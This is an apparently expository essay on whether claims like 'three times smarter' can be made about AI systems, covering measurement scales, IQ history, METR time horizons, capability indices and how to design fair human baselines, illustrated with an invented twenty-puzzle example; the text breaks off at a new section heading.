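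Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, offer a more basic objection to judging machines by an IQ test. They call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman abilities alongside failures that few people would have. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and it is more general when it covers a wider range of them.
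2. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and every finite being does well in some and badly in others.
3. There is no non-arbitrary way to list these goals and environments and decide how much each one counts. For any formula that produces a single score, another formula is about as plausible and gives a very different score.
4. In people, success on puzzles may go along with some broader abilities. AI systems have different designs and histories, so we can't assume that the same abilities go together in them.
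5. A high score on one test, such as an IQ test, therefore does not establish that an AI system has broad abilities.
6. A bizarre failure does not, on its own, show that the system lacks general intelligence. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that people are unintelligent.

The third premise is plausible and resembles the problem of choosing a reference machine for universal intelligence, but its importance is limited. There is no uniquely correct formula for athletic ability either, yet a person's sprint time helps predict how far they can jump. And if one system is better than another at everything, it scores higher whatever the weights are.

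The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise, which researchers can test. If abilities were strongly correlated in some kind of machine, a high score on one test would be decent evidence that such a machine had broad ability, even without a correct scale of intelligence. A bizarre failure would also be stronger evidence against it.

### The reply from prediction

Defenders of broad capability scores can point out that these scores help predict performance on new tasks. Kearns describes research by Ruan and colleagues, who condensed each model's results on many benchmarks into a few numbers and used them to make such predictions. Kearns's own method, which treats model size as a cause of ability and allows for errors in the benchmarks, predicted results on benchmarks outside the original set more accurately.

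The correlations suggest that such predictions could be rather good. A correlation of 0.73 means that one score accounts for about 53% of the variation in another, compared with 20 to 25% for a typical pair of human tests. By this measure, a single benchmark predicts a language model's other results better than a single mental test predicts a person's. It doesn't matter much for prediction if size is the underlying cause, just as a child's age can predict their vocabulary without being a kind of intelligence.

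This is good evidence that benchmark scores are informative beyond the benchmark itself. It is a weaker defence of IQ tests for machines in general, because the predictions concern models and tests similar to those already in the data. Kearns criticises the earlier method on these grounds, saying that its estimates fit the observed benchmarks too closely. Chilson and Schwitzgebel could also reply that most benchmarks sample only a small part of the possible goals and environments, mainly the part that people can write down as questions.

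A broad index is therefore a reasonable guide to how a new language model trained in the usual way will score on the next benchmark. The system in the twenty-puzzle example has no such index, and no similar systems exist from which to calculate one. To find out whether puzzle scores predict anything else, its makers would need to train a number of systems in the same way and give them all several very different tests.

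### A profile instead of a single score

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind divide cognition into ten faculties. They propose to describe a system's abilities without combining them into a single score. Shane Legg, a co-author, had earlier worked with Hutter on a formula that reduced intelligence to a single number.

The procedure has three stages. Testers first give the system many tasks for each faculty that vary in format and difficulty. The tasks should be private, and an independent party should check them. Testers then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large and representative sample of adults. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those adults that the system outperforms in each faculty. A system might outperform 95% of people in memory and 20% in social cognition, and its profile would show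 both figures instead of an average.

This avoids having to decide how much memory is worth compared with social cognition. Testers still have to decide how much each task counts within each faculty, though, because they combine several tasks into one result. The list is also based on human psychology, and Burnell and colleagues accept that AI systems may have abilities that don't fit it. They have not yet shown how well each faculty predicts performance in real life.

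The table applies the framework's definitions to a system that can see a grid and press keys but knows no language and no facts about the world. Such a system could take part in more of the framework than one might expect.

| Faculty | What the system could attempt | What it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detecting edges, shapes and movement | Understanding written or spoken language |
| Generation | Pressing keys, making moves | Writing or speaking |
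| Attention | Ignoring distractions, noticing changes | Following a conversation among several speakers |
| Learning | Forming concepts, learning from rewards or by watching | Learning from explanations in words |
| Memory | Recalling earlier events and positions | Recalling facts about the world |
| Reasoning | Working out rules from shapes | Judging an argument in words |
| Metacognition | Skipping puzzles it would probably get wrong | Describing how it thinks |
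| Executive functions | Planning moves, abandoning a rule that has stopped working | Planning a journey |
| Problem solving | Puzzles and simple games | Problems in law or medicine |
| Social cognition | Cooperating or competing in a game | Taking a hint |

The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which Haznitrama and colleagues also used, would suit such a system. The player matches cards by colour, shape or number and has to work out from feedback which of the three is the rule. In their version, the rule changes without warning after five correct answers in a row. Human players aren't told the rule either, so a system that couldn't understand instructions would be at little disadvantage, provided its makers gave it the feedback as a reward.

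The right-hand column would still lower the system's profile, because the system would rank below nearly everyone in knowledge of the world, however quickly it learned. Burnell and colleagues would correctly take this as a sign that the system would struggle with some real tasks, but it would not count against a claim about how well the system learns. That claim depends mostly on the learning faculty, which they list among the areas with the fewest good tests. The twenty puzzles would provide one task for reasoning, and perhaps one for learning if somebody had recorded the practice, and the rest of the profile would be blank.

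## What could "three times smarter" mean?

"Three times smarter" has no agreed meaning, because nobody has established a scale of intelligence with a true zero and equal units. The phrase can still mean three times as much of something countable, such as correct answers or minutes of work, but the multiple then depends heavily on what one counts. In the invented twenty-puzzle example, the same answer sheets can give a multiple of 3, 7 or 21.

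### Four types of scale

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) sorts scales by how much one can change their numbers without losing information.

| Type | What the numbers record | Harmless changes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Which things are the same | Swapping any number for another | Numbers on football shirts |
| Ordinal | Also which is greater | Anything that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
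| Interval | Also which differences are equal | Multiplying by a constant or adding one | Degrees Celsius |
| Ratio | Also which ratios are equal | Multiplying by a constant | Length and weight |

A 20°C day is "twice as warm" as a 10°C day on a Celsius thermometer, but only 1.36 times as warm on a Fahrenheit one, which reads 68 and 50 degrees. Both thermometers are accurate, but the ratios differ because people chose a different zero point for each scale.

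Even putting AI systems in order of intelligence needs evidence. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which applies Stevens's scale types to AI, requires comparisons to be consistent across repeated tests and transitive. If system A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no single ranking describes them.

Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that designers of statistical software rely on Stevens's scale types while ignoring old criticisms and decades of newer methods. Even Stevens thought that banning averages of ordinal scores would probably serve no good purpose. But this dispute is mostly about which statistics people may calculate, and it doesn't justify using a multiple that changes whenever someone moves the scale's zero.

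### Why an IQ score is not an amount

Testers produce a modern IQ scale by ranking a large sample of people of the same age and converting the ranks into numbers that follow a bell curve. The average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread, is 15. An IQ of 130 puts a person in roughly the top 2%. As Haier (2014) explains in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)*, this does not make the person 30% smarter than someone with an IQ of 100. If psychologists had chosen an average of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, the same person would score 700 and seem 40% smarter.

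Psychologists disagree about whether IQ is an interval scale. Haier says it is, although he also says that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same as one from 133 to 136, which is hard to reconcile with equal intervals. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* calls IQ scores ordinal at best. Stevens described intelligence tests as ordinal scales meant to approximate interval ones. "Three times smarter" would be meaningless on any of these views, because neither ordinal nor interval scales support ratios.

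### Mental age and the search for a zero

Early IQ scores were quotients. Testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so an eight-year-old who performed like an average ten-year-old had an IQ of 125. A five-year-old who performed at the same level had an IQ of 200. That child's mental age was twice their actual age, but the ratio doesn't measure how much more intelligence a ten-year-old has than a five-year-old.

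In *The Mental Age Concept* (1926), L. L. Thurstone argued that mental age was a failure as a measure. It had two definitions that give different answers: the age at which a given performance is average, and the average age of the people who perform that way. The first also breaks down for adults, because average performance stops rising somewhere in the teens. If it stops at 16, an average 40-year-old performs the same as an average 16-year-old, and so has a mental age of both 16 and 40. Testers got around this by setting the adult level at 16 or 18, but above-average adults still had no mental age under this definition, because no age group's average is as high as their performance.

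Using a machine's age makes the quotient even stranger. If the system in the twenty-puzzle example finished training after one month and performs like an average sixteen-year-old, its IQ is 19,200.

Thurstone wanted testers to report how a person ranks among others of the same age, roughly as they do now, but he also looked for a true zero. His earlier paper, *A Method of Scaling Psychological and Educational Tests*, had placed questions on a common scale by assuming that intelligence at each age roughly follows a bell curve. In *The Absolute Zero in Intelligence Measurement*, he found that scores varied more within an age group as the group's average rose. He located the zero by extending this trend back to the point where the scores would not vary at all.

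For example, suppose five-year-olds average 20 points with a standard deviation of 3, and ten-year-olds average 40 with a standard deviation of 5. The standard deviation falls by 1 for every 10-point drop in the average, so it would reach zero at an average of −10. Measured from −10, the two averages are 30 and 50, so ten-year-olds have about 1.7 times as much test intelligence as five-year-olds, rather than the factor of 2 given by the raw averages.

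The method is ingenious, but its zero lies outside the range of the data, and the position of that zero depends on the bell-curve assumption. Also, children who all perform alike on a test may still have some intelligence. Nearly ninety years later, Haier wrote that there was still no ratio scale of intelligence.

Haier saw some promise in a proposal by the psychologist Arthur Jensen to measure how many milliseconds people take to do simple mental tasks. Time is on a ratio scale, and people who respond faster tend to score higher on intelligence tests. But faster chips could halve a machine's response time without changing its answers.

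### The twenty-puzzle scores again

The system solved 18 puzzles, three times the staff's average of 6. The laboratory could instead compare errors, which were 2 for the system and 14 for the staff, or the odds of success, which were 9 to 1 and 3 to 7. It could also use the five employees as the norm for an IQ scale. Their scores have a standard deviation of about 3.2, so the system's score is 3.8 standard deviations above their average. Multiplying by 15 and adding 100 gives an "IQ" of about 157.

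The table repeats these calculations after adding puzzles that make no difference between the system and the staff.

| Comparison | Original twenty | Plus twenty that everyone solves | Plus twenty that nobody solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3 times as many | 1.5 times as many | 3 times as many |
| Errors | One seventh as many | One seventh as many | About two thirds as many |
| Odds of success | 21 times as high | 10 times as high | 4.6 times as high |
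| "IQ" | 157 | 157 | 157 |

If the test had included an easy warm-up section, the laboratory's "three times" would have been "one and a half times", with no change in the system or the staff. *Applying Bayesian checks of cancellation axioms for interval scaling in limited samples* raises a related concern about psychology, where many studies use the number of correct answers as a measure of underlying ability.

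The "IQ" row depends on how much the employees' scores differ from one another, so it is less stable than it looks. If they had scored 5, 5, 6, 7 and 7, their average would still be 6, but the system's "IQ" would be 280. Even an IQ of 157 corresponds to about one person in 14,000 on a bell curve, and five people's scores are weak evidence for a result that rare.

### Working time as a unit

Some newer scales use units that mean something outside the test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt them, and fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

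chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b determines how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and b equal to 1 would succeed at 80% of 15-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

A second invented model has a horizon of 50 minutes at 50% success and b equal to 2. The first model's horizon is 1.2 times as long as the second's at that success rate. At 80% success, the first model's horizon is 15 minutes and the second's is 25. Which model is ahead, and by how much, depends on the success rate at which METR reports the horizon.

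METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, gave GPT-4 a horizon of 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 a horizon of 214 minutes, which is 61 times as long. METR later lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, which would still leave a multiple of around 50. Minutes are on a ratio scale, so this multiple is legitimate and can help someone decide how long a task to delegate, but it doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 50 times as intelligent as GPT-4.

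Doublings of a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, need not reflect similar gains in ability, because a longer task may simply contain more steps of the same difficulty. Suppose a model is equally likely to fail in every hour of work. To double its horizon from one hour to two, it has to raise its hourly success rate from 50% to 71%. To go from 16 hours to 32, it only has to go from about 96% to 98%, and better error-checking might account for much of that improvement.

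### Rarity as a unit

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, see human working time as an improvement on ordinary benchmark scores, but they want a unit that covers many abilities and a broader population than skilled workers. They propose using the share of the world's people who can answer a question:

level = −log_B(share who succeed)

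The base, B, is the factor by which the number of people who can answer a question falls at each level. With a base of 10, one person in 10 can answer a question at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 10,000 at level 4. Going from level 2 to level 4 therefore doubles the level but divides the number of people who can answer by 100. "Twice as difficult" could mean that the level is doubled or that half as many people can answer, and these are very different claims.

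The scheme builds on ADeLe, an existing set of 18 scales for demands such as attention, reasoning and knowledge. A language model reads each question and rates each demand, normally from 0 to 5. According to *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, the designers intended these as ratio scales, so that level 6 would represent twice the demand of level 3. Stevens had thought psychologists could do without a zero because people's abilities differ little compared with how far they are from zero. The ADeLe designers argue that AI is different, since one can reduce a machine's computing power to nothing.

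Romero and colleagues found that the steps on these scales were far from equal. They compared the ratings with estimates of how many people would succeed, and calculated a base for each demand, which is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each step up. The base was about 32 for "volume" (how much a task involves), 17 for attention and 5 for knowledge. For comprehension it was close to 1, so people would do about as well on questions rated high as on those rated low. A level 4 in attention and a level 4 in comprehension were therefore not comparable before the correction, even though both scales used the same numbers and the same intended zero.

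The larger difficulty is that nobody has tested the whole world. Romero and colleagues start from school assessments such as PISA and TIMSS and several reasoning tests, and use language models to estimate how the world population would do. The prompt includes the question, its answer, a description of the people who took the test, their success rate, and a description of the world population. The model then predicts the world's success rate, allowing for factors such as age, schooling, forgetting, health and language.

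To check these predictions, the researchers gave the models the results of one subgroup, such as younger people, and asked them to predict the success rate of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning questions, the average error was 3 to 4 percentage points, about half the error from using the subgroup's own rate. On TIMSS, which covers mathematics and science in many countries, the error was 12 to 16 points. The TIMSS predictions had correlations of around 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the subgroups' unadjusted rates, so the models seem to have made the ordering of the questions worse.

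These checks are also easier than the real task, because the world includes many people unlike anyone in the samples. Small errors matter more for rare abilities. An error of 3 percentage points hardly changes a question's level if the true success rate is 50%, but estimating 4% when the true rate is 1% moves the question from level 2 to level 1.4. That is a serious problem on a scale meant for comparing machines with exceptional people.

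### A scale fixed by convention

The Epoch Capabilities Index rates AI models without reference to a human population. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks by giving each benchmark a difficulty and each model an ability. It adjusts these numbers so that the gap between a model's ability and a benchmark's difficulty predicts the model's score on that benchmark as closely as possible.

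The fit depends only on the gaps between abilities and difficulties. Adding 50 to every ability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the data can't determine where zero is. Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150, which puts GPT-4 at 125.8.

GPT-5 scores 1.19 times as much as GPT-4 on this index, compared with 61 times as much on METR's original figures. If Epoch had used 30 and 50 for its two reference models, GPT-4 would score 25.8 and GPT-5 would score 1.9 times as much. Under Stevens's test, a scale isn't a ratio scale if it remains just as useful after a constant is added to every score. The index can rank models and track the gaps between them, provided the statistical model is sound, but the ratio of two scores is meaningless.

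### Above the best human

Rarity stops working as a unit once a machine does better than everyone. There are about eight billion people, so the best person in the world is one in eight billion. That is just under level 10 with a base of 10, or an IQ of about 195 on a bell curve. We can calculate how rare an IQ of 250 would be, but no existing population is large enough for us to expect to find such a person.

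A proposal that circulated online in August 2026 shows how close machines have come to this limit in mathematics. It assigns AI systems a "Math IQ" based on how few people can match them in competitions. To do this, it compares the number of people who reach each stage with the about 4.1 million people born in the United States each year.

| Achievement | People per year in the US | Rarity | "Math IQ" |
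|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifying for the AIME, a national competition | About 7,000 | 1 in 600 | 144 |
| Joining the team for the International Mathematical Olympiad | 6 | 1 in 680,000 | 170 |
| Winning an Olympiad gold medal | About 5 | 1 in 820,000 | 171 |
| Perfect Olympiad score | About 0.5 | 1 in 8 million | 177 |

AI systems scored 42 out of 42 at the Olympiad in July 2026, under the same official grading as the human contestants. Under the proposal, their Math IQ is therefore at least 177.

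The method has the advantage of using published results instead of a handful of volunteers, but it counts the people who reached each stage, not those who could have. Most teenagers never train for the Olympiad, and the United States can send only six of those who do. If ten times as many people could earn a perfect score with the right training, the rarity would fall to 1 in 820,000 and the Math IQ to 171. A tenfold error in the count changes the result by only six points, so the Math IQ is fairly robust, but this also means that a small difference in Math IQ can correspond to an enormous difference in rarity.

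One critic of the whole approach argues that AI has no coherent IQ and that talk of one distorts debates about safety. The choice of scale is a separate problem from whether mathematical performance reflects general intelligence in a machine. Calling the figure "Math IQ" at least limits the claim to mathematics, but even there a score of 177 does not mean 1.77 times the ability of an average person.

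The test has also reached its ceiling. Two systems with 42 out of 42 could differ greatly, and their scores wouldn't show which is better. Time horizons have a similar problem, since METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Harder tasks also take longer to time, because people have to work through them first.

Beyond that point, testers can compare machines with one another, as Elo ratings do for Go programs. This can show that one machine is well ahead of another even if no one knows how far either is above people. But testers still need problems that some of the machines fail to solve.

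The "Math IQ" proposal also describes a test for superhuman machines, in which a machine writes questions that human experts can't answer even with tools, but whose answers are easy to check. Readers pointed out that writing such questions can be trivial, because anyone can scramble a secret word with a one-way code and challenge others to recover it. To fix this, the test could require the machine to solve its own questions without the answer key, or require a different machine to solve them.

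*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) makes more systematic use of the same fact, that a question can be easier to write than to answer. The test starts with a pattern, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy", and generates a sequence for the examinee to continue. A fairly small language model is the reference machine and checks the answer by following the pattern, which is much easier than discovering it. The test rejects ambiguous sequences, such as a, b, b, c, c, which could continue with c if each letter appears once more than the last, or with d if every letter after the first appears twice.

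The difficulty of a question, in bits, depends on the simplest known description of the pattern:

difficulty = bits needed for the description + log₂(number of processing steps)

The first part is smaller when the reference machine assigns the description a higher probability given the start of the sequence. If the description needs 25 bits and the model takes 1,024 steps to follow it, the difficulty is 25 + log₂(1,024) = 25 + 10 = 35 bits. Each extra bit doubles the estimated effort of finding the answer. Testers can calculate a question's difficulty this way before any person or machine has solved it.

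Hernández-Orallo describes this as a ratio scale running from zero to infinity. He gave the test to twelve language models, and their performance fell as difficulty rose, with a rank correlation of −0.79. Their measured abilities also had a correlation of 0.76 with the Epoch index. These results are encouraging, but a rank correlation is only evidence that the questions are in the right order, not that the scale has a true zero or equal units. The difficulty of each question also depends on which language model is used to calculate it, much as universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine.

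Even if the scale has all the properties Hernández-Orallo claims for it, a multiple on it still needs explaining. A machine that can solve 105-bit questions scores three times as high as one that can solve only those up to 35 bits, but the extra 70 bits require about a billion trillion times as much searching. Many of the questions also draw on human culture, so a system that knew nothing about the world could not name the countries around the Mediterranean, however quickly it learned grid puzzles.

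## Which people should the system be compared with, and under what conditions?

Which people the system should be compared with depends on what the laboratory claims. If it claims the system is better than people in general, it needs a broad sample of adults. If it claims the system is superhuman, it needs the best performers it can find. Both groups should take the test under conditions that let them do well. Even then, the comparison can't show whether people or the system learn better, because adults bring decades of experience that are very different from the system's history.

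### Five employees, several answers

In the invented twenty-puzzle example, the laboratory compared its system's score of 18 with the average score of five employees. It could have compared the system with the same five people in other ways.

| Comparison | Human score | System's score as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Worst employee | 2 | 9 |
| Average employee | 6 | 3 |
| Best employee | 10 | 1.8 |
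| All five as a team, if they solved the same easy puzzles | 10 | 1.8 |
| All five as a team, if their successes were unrelated | About 17 | 1.1 |
| All five as a team, if they solved puzzles as different as possible | 20 | 0.9 |

The team rows count a puzzle as solved if anyone solved it. If the employees' successes were unrelated, the chance that all five missed a puzzle would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 15%, so together they would solve about 17. The answer sheets would show which row is correct. Pooling somewhat overstates the team's ability, because it assumes that when one member found a correct answer, the other four would always recognise it.

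The best human score also depends on how many people take the test, so the best score among five people is a poor estimate of the best in the world. If scores followed a bell curve with the same average and spread as the staff's, the best of 500 people would probably solve 15 or 16 puzzles.

Students are easy for university researchers to recruit, but they are young and used to tests, so they may well do better than adults in general. Experts are a more useful comparison for judging whether a system could do a skilled job. Teams are also a useful comparison because people usually do difficult work together.

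The laboratory's employees are a poor comparison group for almost any claim about the system's intelligence. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises against using members of the research team, who have their own ideas about how to do the task. Employees who helped design the puzzles could have an unfair advantage, and any who take the test between meetings could do worse than usual.

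### What published comparisons leave out

Published baselines are often not much better documented than the laboratory's. Cowley and colleagues examined a report that language models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE, a collection of language tests. The papers behind the human scores variously omitted the number of participants, the recruitment method and the spread of scores. Another paper claimed better-than-human image recognition after testing one person.

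In 2025 Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines used to evaluate large AI models. They concluded that existing methods were not rigorous or well documented enough to measure differences between people and AI reliably. Small samples were common, and some researchers claimed scores "above human average" without specifying which humans they meant. Wei and colleagues recommend calculating in advance how many people a study needs, avoiding bias when recruiting them, and reporting the uncertainty in both human and machine scores. They also ask researchers to disclose when people took a shortened or altered test.

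Some benchmarks have no human data, and their official answers may differ from the ones people would give. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and what other people believe. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7% of the time. When they judged whether a remark was supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, which is less than the 50% expected from guessing.

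A machine that matched 90% of those official answers would look far better than people, but it might only have learned to agree with whoever wrote them. The experiment may overstate the problem, because Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective topics and had people move sliders instead of picking an answer. They also say their recommendations may not apply in the same way to tests of abstract reasoning such as ARC-AGI. Even so, if two rules fit the examples in one of the twenty puzzles, an employee could find one that fits and still lose the point.

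McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting test results. They wrote it for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, but much of it would suit other subjects. A developer that uses a human baseline should report:

- how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and any likely bias in the sample
- their scores, the uncertainty in those scores and any differences between their test and the model's
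- how much time they had and typically used, what tools they could use and what motivated them to do well

A developer without a human baseline should explain why and give another reference point, such as thresholds set by a panel of experts. STREAM grades the reporting, not the test, so a laboratory could earn full marks for its baseline by honestly describing a bad comparison. That would still help readers, few of whom would be impressed by a claim that a system is "three times smarter" than people if they knew the people were five of the laboratory's employees. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three reports on leading models against the standard and found noticeable differences.

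### Conditions on the day

Elicitation is the effort testers make to draw out a system's best performance. McCaslin and colleagues point out that human participants need it too, because testing them carelessly produces a low baseline that makes the machine look better.

People need clear instructions and a few practice items, or they may spend the first puzzles working out how to enter an answer, which a trained system has already learned. They also need enough time. If the five employees took the test in a one-hour lunch break, they had three minutes per puzzle, while people took about five minutes on a typical ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Pen and paper also matter, because without them a person has to remember everything they have seen, while a program may have a perfect record of it.

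The number of attempts can change the result a great deal. Suppose the system had three independent attempts at each puzzle, and the laboratory counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt succeeded. A 54% chance of success per attempt would be enough for an average score of 18. With a single attempt, the same system would average about 11, barely above the best employee's score. People gain less from extra attempts if they keep making the same mistake, so giving people and the system the same number of attempts may still help the system more.

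Pay and motivation affect people in ways that have no close equivalent for most machines. *H-ARC* (2024), the source of the online workers' average scores on ARC-AGI-1, warns that those averages might have been different if the researchers had paid more for correct answers, put people under more time pressure or recruited from a broader population.

Whether people or language models score higher can also depend on whether the puzzles are presented as pictures or text, as the matrix tests showed. If the system received each puzzle as a list of numbers, giving the employees the same list would make the conditions identical but probably not fair.

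### Performance and competence

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) bases fair comparison on the distinction between competence and performance. Competence is what a person, animal or machine knows, and performance is what it does when tested. For example, babies seem to know something about gravity, because they look longer at an object that floats without support, as if surprised. They still drop their toys as though they knew nothing about it, but this may simply be because they have poor control of their hands.

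Firestone wants what he calls species-fair comparisons, in which such limits don't decide the result. He describes three approaches:

1. Give the machine human limits. Tiny changes to a picture of a cat, too small for people to see, can make an image program label it a dog. One group of researchers required the changes to work on programs that saw the picture through a model of the human eye. The altered cat then looked like a dog to people too, if they saw it only briefly.
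2. Give people the machine's limits. Some programs label a meaningless pattern a "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd until one learns that they have to choose from a fixed list. People who had to choose from the same labels agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict.
3. Give each a suitable version of the task. Psychologists who study how rewards affect learning give rats water and adults money, since a rat has no use for dollars.

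This could become an excuse for every failure, so Firestone suggests removing the suspected obstacle and testing again. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English words, so researchers raised a chimpanzee called Nim among people and taught him sign language. He learned some signs but not the grammar, which is much better evidence of a real difference than his failure to speak.

Firestone gives a similar example for machines. Nine image networks did little or no better than chance at judging whether two shapes were the same, although they had no obvious handicap. The researchers who tested them attributed this to a basic weakness of networks without feedback connections. But Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, found that such tasks might not require feedback. A fair test can therefore show that particular machines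 fail, but it is much weaker evidence about what all machines of that type can do.

A system can also succeed without having the capability being tested. *Just aware enough* (2026) describes a definition by Harding and Sharadin, in which a model has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", under suitable conditions and not by coincidence. A system that had memorised the answers to the twenty puzzles would score well without meeting this definition.

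Critics can also be unfair to machines by judging them against an inflated idea of what humans can do. The philosopher Cameron Buckner calls judging nonhumans this way "anthropofabulation" in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*. A critic who says that any child could solve the two puzzles the system missed should check whether any of the five employees solved them.

### Decades of experience against none

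Even if the laboratory recruited a good sample of adults, paid them well, and gave them and the system the same instructions, practice and time, the adults would have far more prior experience. A thirty-year-old has been awake for about 175,000 hours and in that time has handled objects, counted things and looked for patterns, none of which the system has done.

This makes the system's 18 look more impressive, but the system may have far more experience of puzzles than the adult. If it practised on ten million of them, a person who took five minutes over each would need about 140 years of waking life to catch up. There is no way to convert the adult's broad experience into an equivalent amount of the system's narrow experience. Limiting both to ten practice puzzles on the day of the test doesn't remove either advantage.

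The laboratory could choose among three designs, which answer different questions.

### Ordinary adults

Researchers could test adults who are free to use everything they know. This is the right design for finding out whether the system is better than people at these puzzles, because people will bring their knowledge to any real use of the same skill. Using a large, representative sample of adults, as Google DeepMind proposes, would make the result apply to people outside a single office.

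This design provides good evidence about skill but very little about general intelligence, because a win could come from extra practice and a loss from missing knowledge.

### People without familiar cues

A second design removes cues that let people use what they already know, as the masked video games did. Cowley and colleagues tried this with a test of learning from very few examples. The 134 participants studied computer-generated objects that resembled nothing in the real world. Each participant saw five classes of object, with five examples of each, and then a single example of a new class. The researchers named the classes with letters because meaningful names might have helped participants, and showed blurred reminders because people, unlike programs, forget pictures. Participants then classified further objects.

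| Examples seen of the correct class | People, easy | Program, easy | People, hard | Program, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 94.6% | 92.7% | 71.9% | 79.6% |
| One | 95.8% | 54.4% | 70.4% | 36.7% |

The program beat people on the hard questions with five examples, but people got nearly twice as many right as the program with one example. A researcher who had tested only with five examples could have reported that the program was better than people at learning difficult categories.

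The comparison is still uneven. The program had trained on photographs, and the people had spent their lives looking at objects, so both had prior knowledge. The researchers also blame the program's drop in performance on how it handled classes with unequal numbers of examples, so a different program might have done much better.

This design is most useful when people take both the ordinary and the masked version, because the difference shows how much familiar cues help them. Its results are a poor basis for claims about how much smarter the system is than people. Suppose masking the twenty puzzles cut the employees' average from 6 to 3 and left the system's score at 18. The system would go from "three times smarter" to "six times smarter" even though its own score hadn't changed.

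### Learning curves

The third design measures how scores improve with practice. The laboratory would invent a new family of puzzles that neither the people nor the system had seen, and present them one at a time, giving the correct answer after each. It would then compare how many puzzles the people and the system needed to reach the same standard, as Chollet recommends.

People and machines have to meet the same standard in the same way, which researchers have not always managed. In the Synthetic Visual Reasoning Test, the learner sorts images according to a hidden rule. Researchers recorded how many images people saw before they got seven right in a row, but they scored machines by the percentage of test images they sorted correctly. *Program synthesis performance constrained by non-linear spatial relations* (2019) discusses how to compare the two. An earlier conversion assumed that everyone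 who got seven in a row had mastered the rule perfectly and that everyone else was guessing:

human accuracy = (1 + share of people who succeed) ÷ 2

If 80% of people succeed, the conversion gives a human accuracy of 90%. But someone who is right only 90% of the time still has a 48% chance (0.9⁷) of getting any particular seven images right. People can therefore succeed without being perfect, so the conversion overestimates their accuracy. The 2019 paper instead calculates how likely a trained machine would be to pass the human version of the test, which is fairer.

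Suppose adults typically got seven of the new puzzles right in a row after twelve attempts, and the system did so after eight. That would be good evidence that the system, as it is now, learns this kind of puzzle faster than adults. The laboratory would have to let the system keep learning during the test, because a network that can no longer change can improve only by using what it remembers from earlier puzzles.

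This still matches experience only from the start of the test. To match earlier experience too, the laboratory would need people who had learned nothing but puzzles, and nobody could ethically raise a child that way. Nim's teachers instead gave the chimpanzee something like a child's upbringing, and could then compare him with children of similar experience. Researchers could try to do the same for a machine, but it would no longer be a system with no prior knowledge of the world.

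A laboratory can record the system's learning from its first puzzle onward by saving and testing checkpoints, but no equivalent record exists for the employees, whose first measured scores already reflect decades of learning.

### The case against human baselines

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that AI evaluation relies too much on contests between people and machines, and that these contests encourage developers to build replacements for workers. They would rather measure how much better a person does with the system's help. They cite research in which making an AI more accurate on its own could make a team of people and AI less effective, because people found the AI harder to predict.

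There are also practical objections to using a human baseline. Human scores vary with how participants are recruited and paid, good studies are expensive, and human abilities are a rather arbitrary standard for a machine with different strengths. Readers may also learn little from a human baseline once machines are far ahead, and McCaslin and colleagues accept this as a reason to leave one out.

These are good reasons not to make human baselines the only standard, but a laboratory that wants to call its system superhuman still has to compare it with humans. Kulveit and colleagues don't propose abandoning tests of machines on their own, which they say answer a different question. McCaslin and colleagues warn that if machines are compared only with one another, each new model can look like a small step from the last while the overall level becomes worrying.

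The laboratory could avoid this problem by not comparing its system with people. It could instead report that the system solved 18 of 20 puzzles and that the best earlier program solved, say, 5. Other researchers would find that useful, and nobody would need to recruit volunteers, but the laboratory could no longer claim that its system is smarter than humans.

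## How much can a small number of tasks show?

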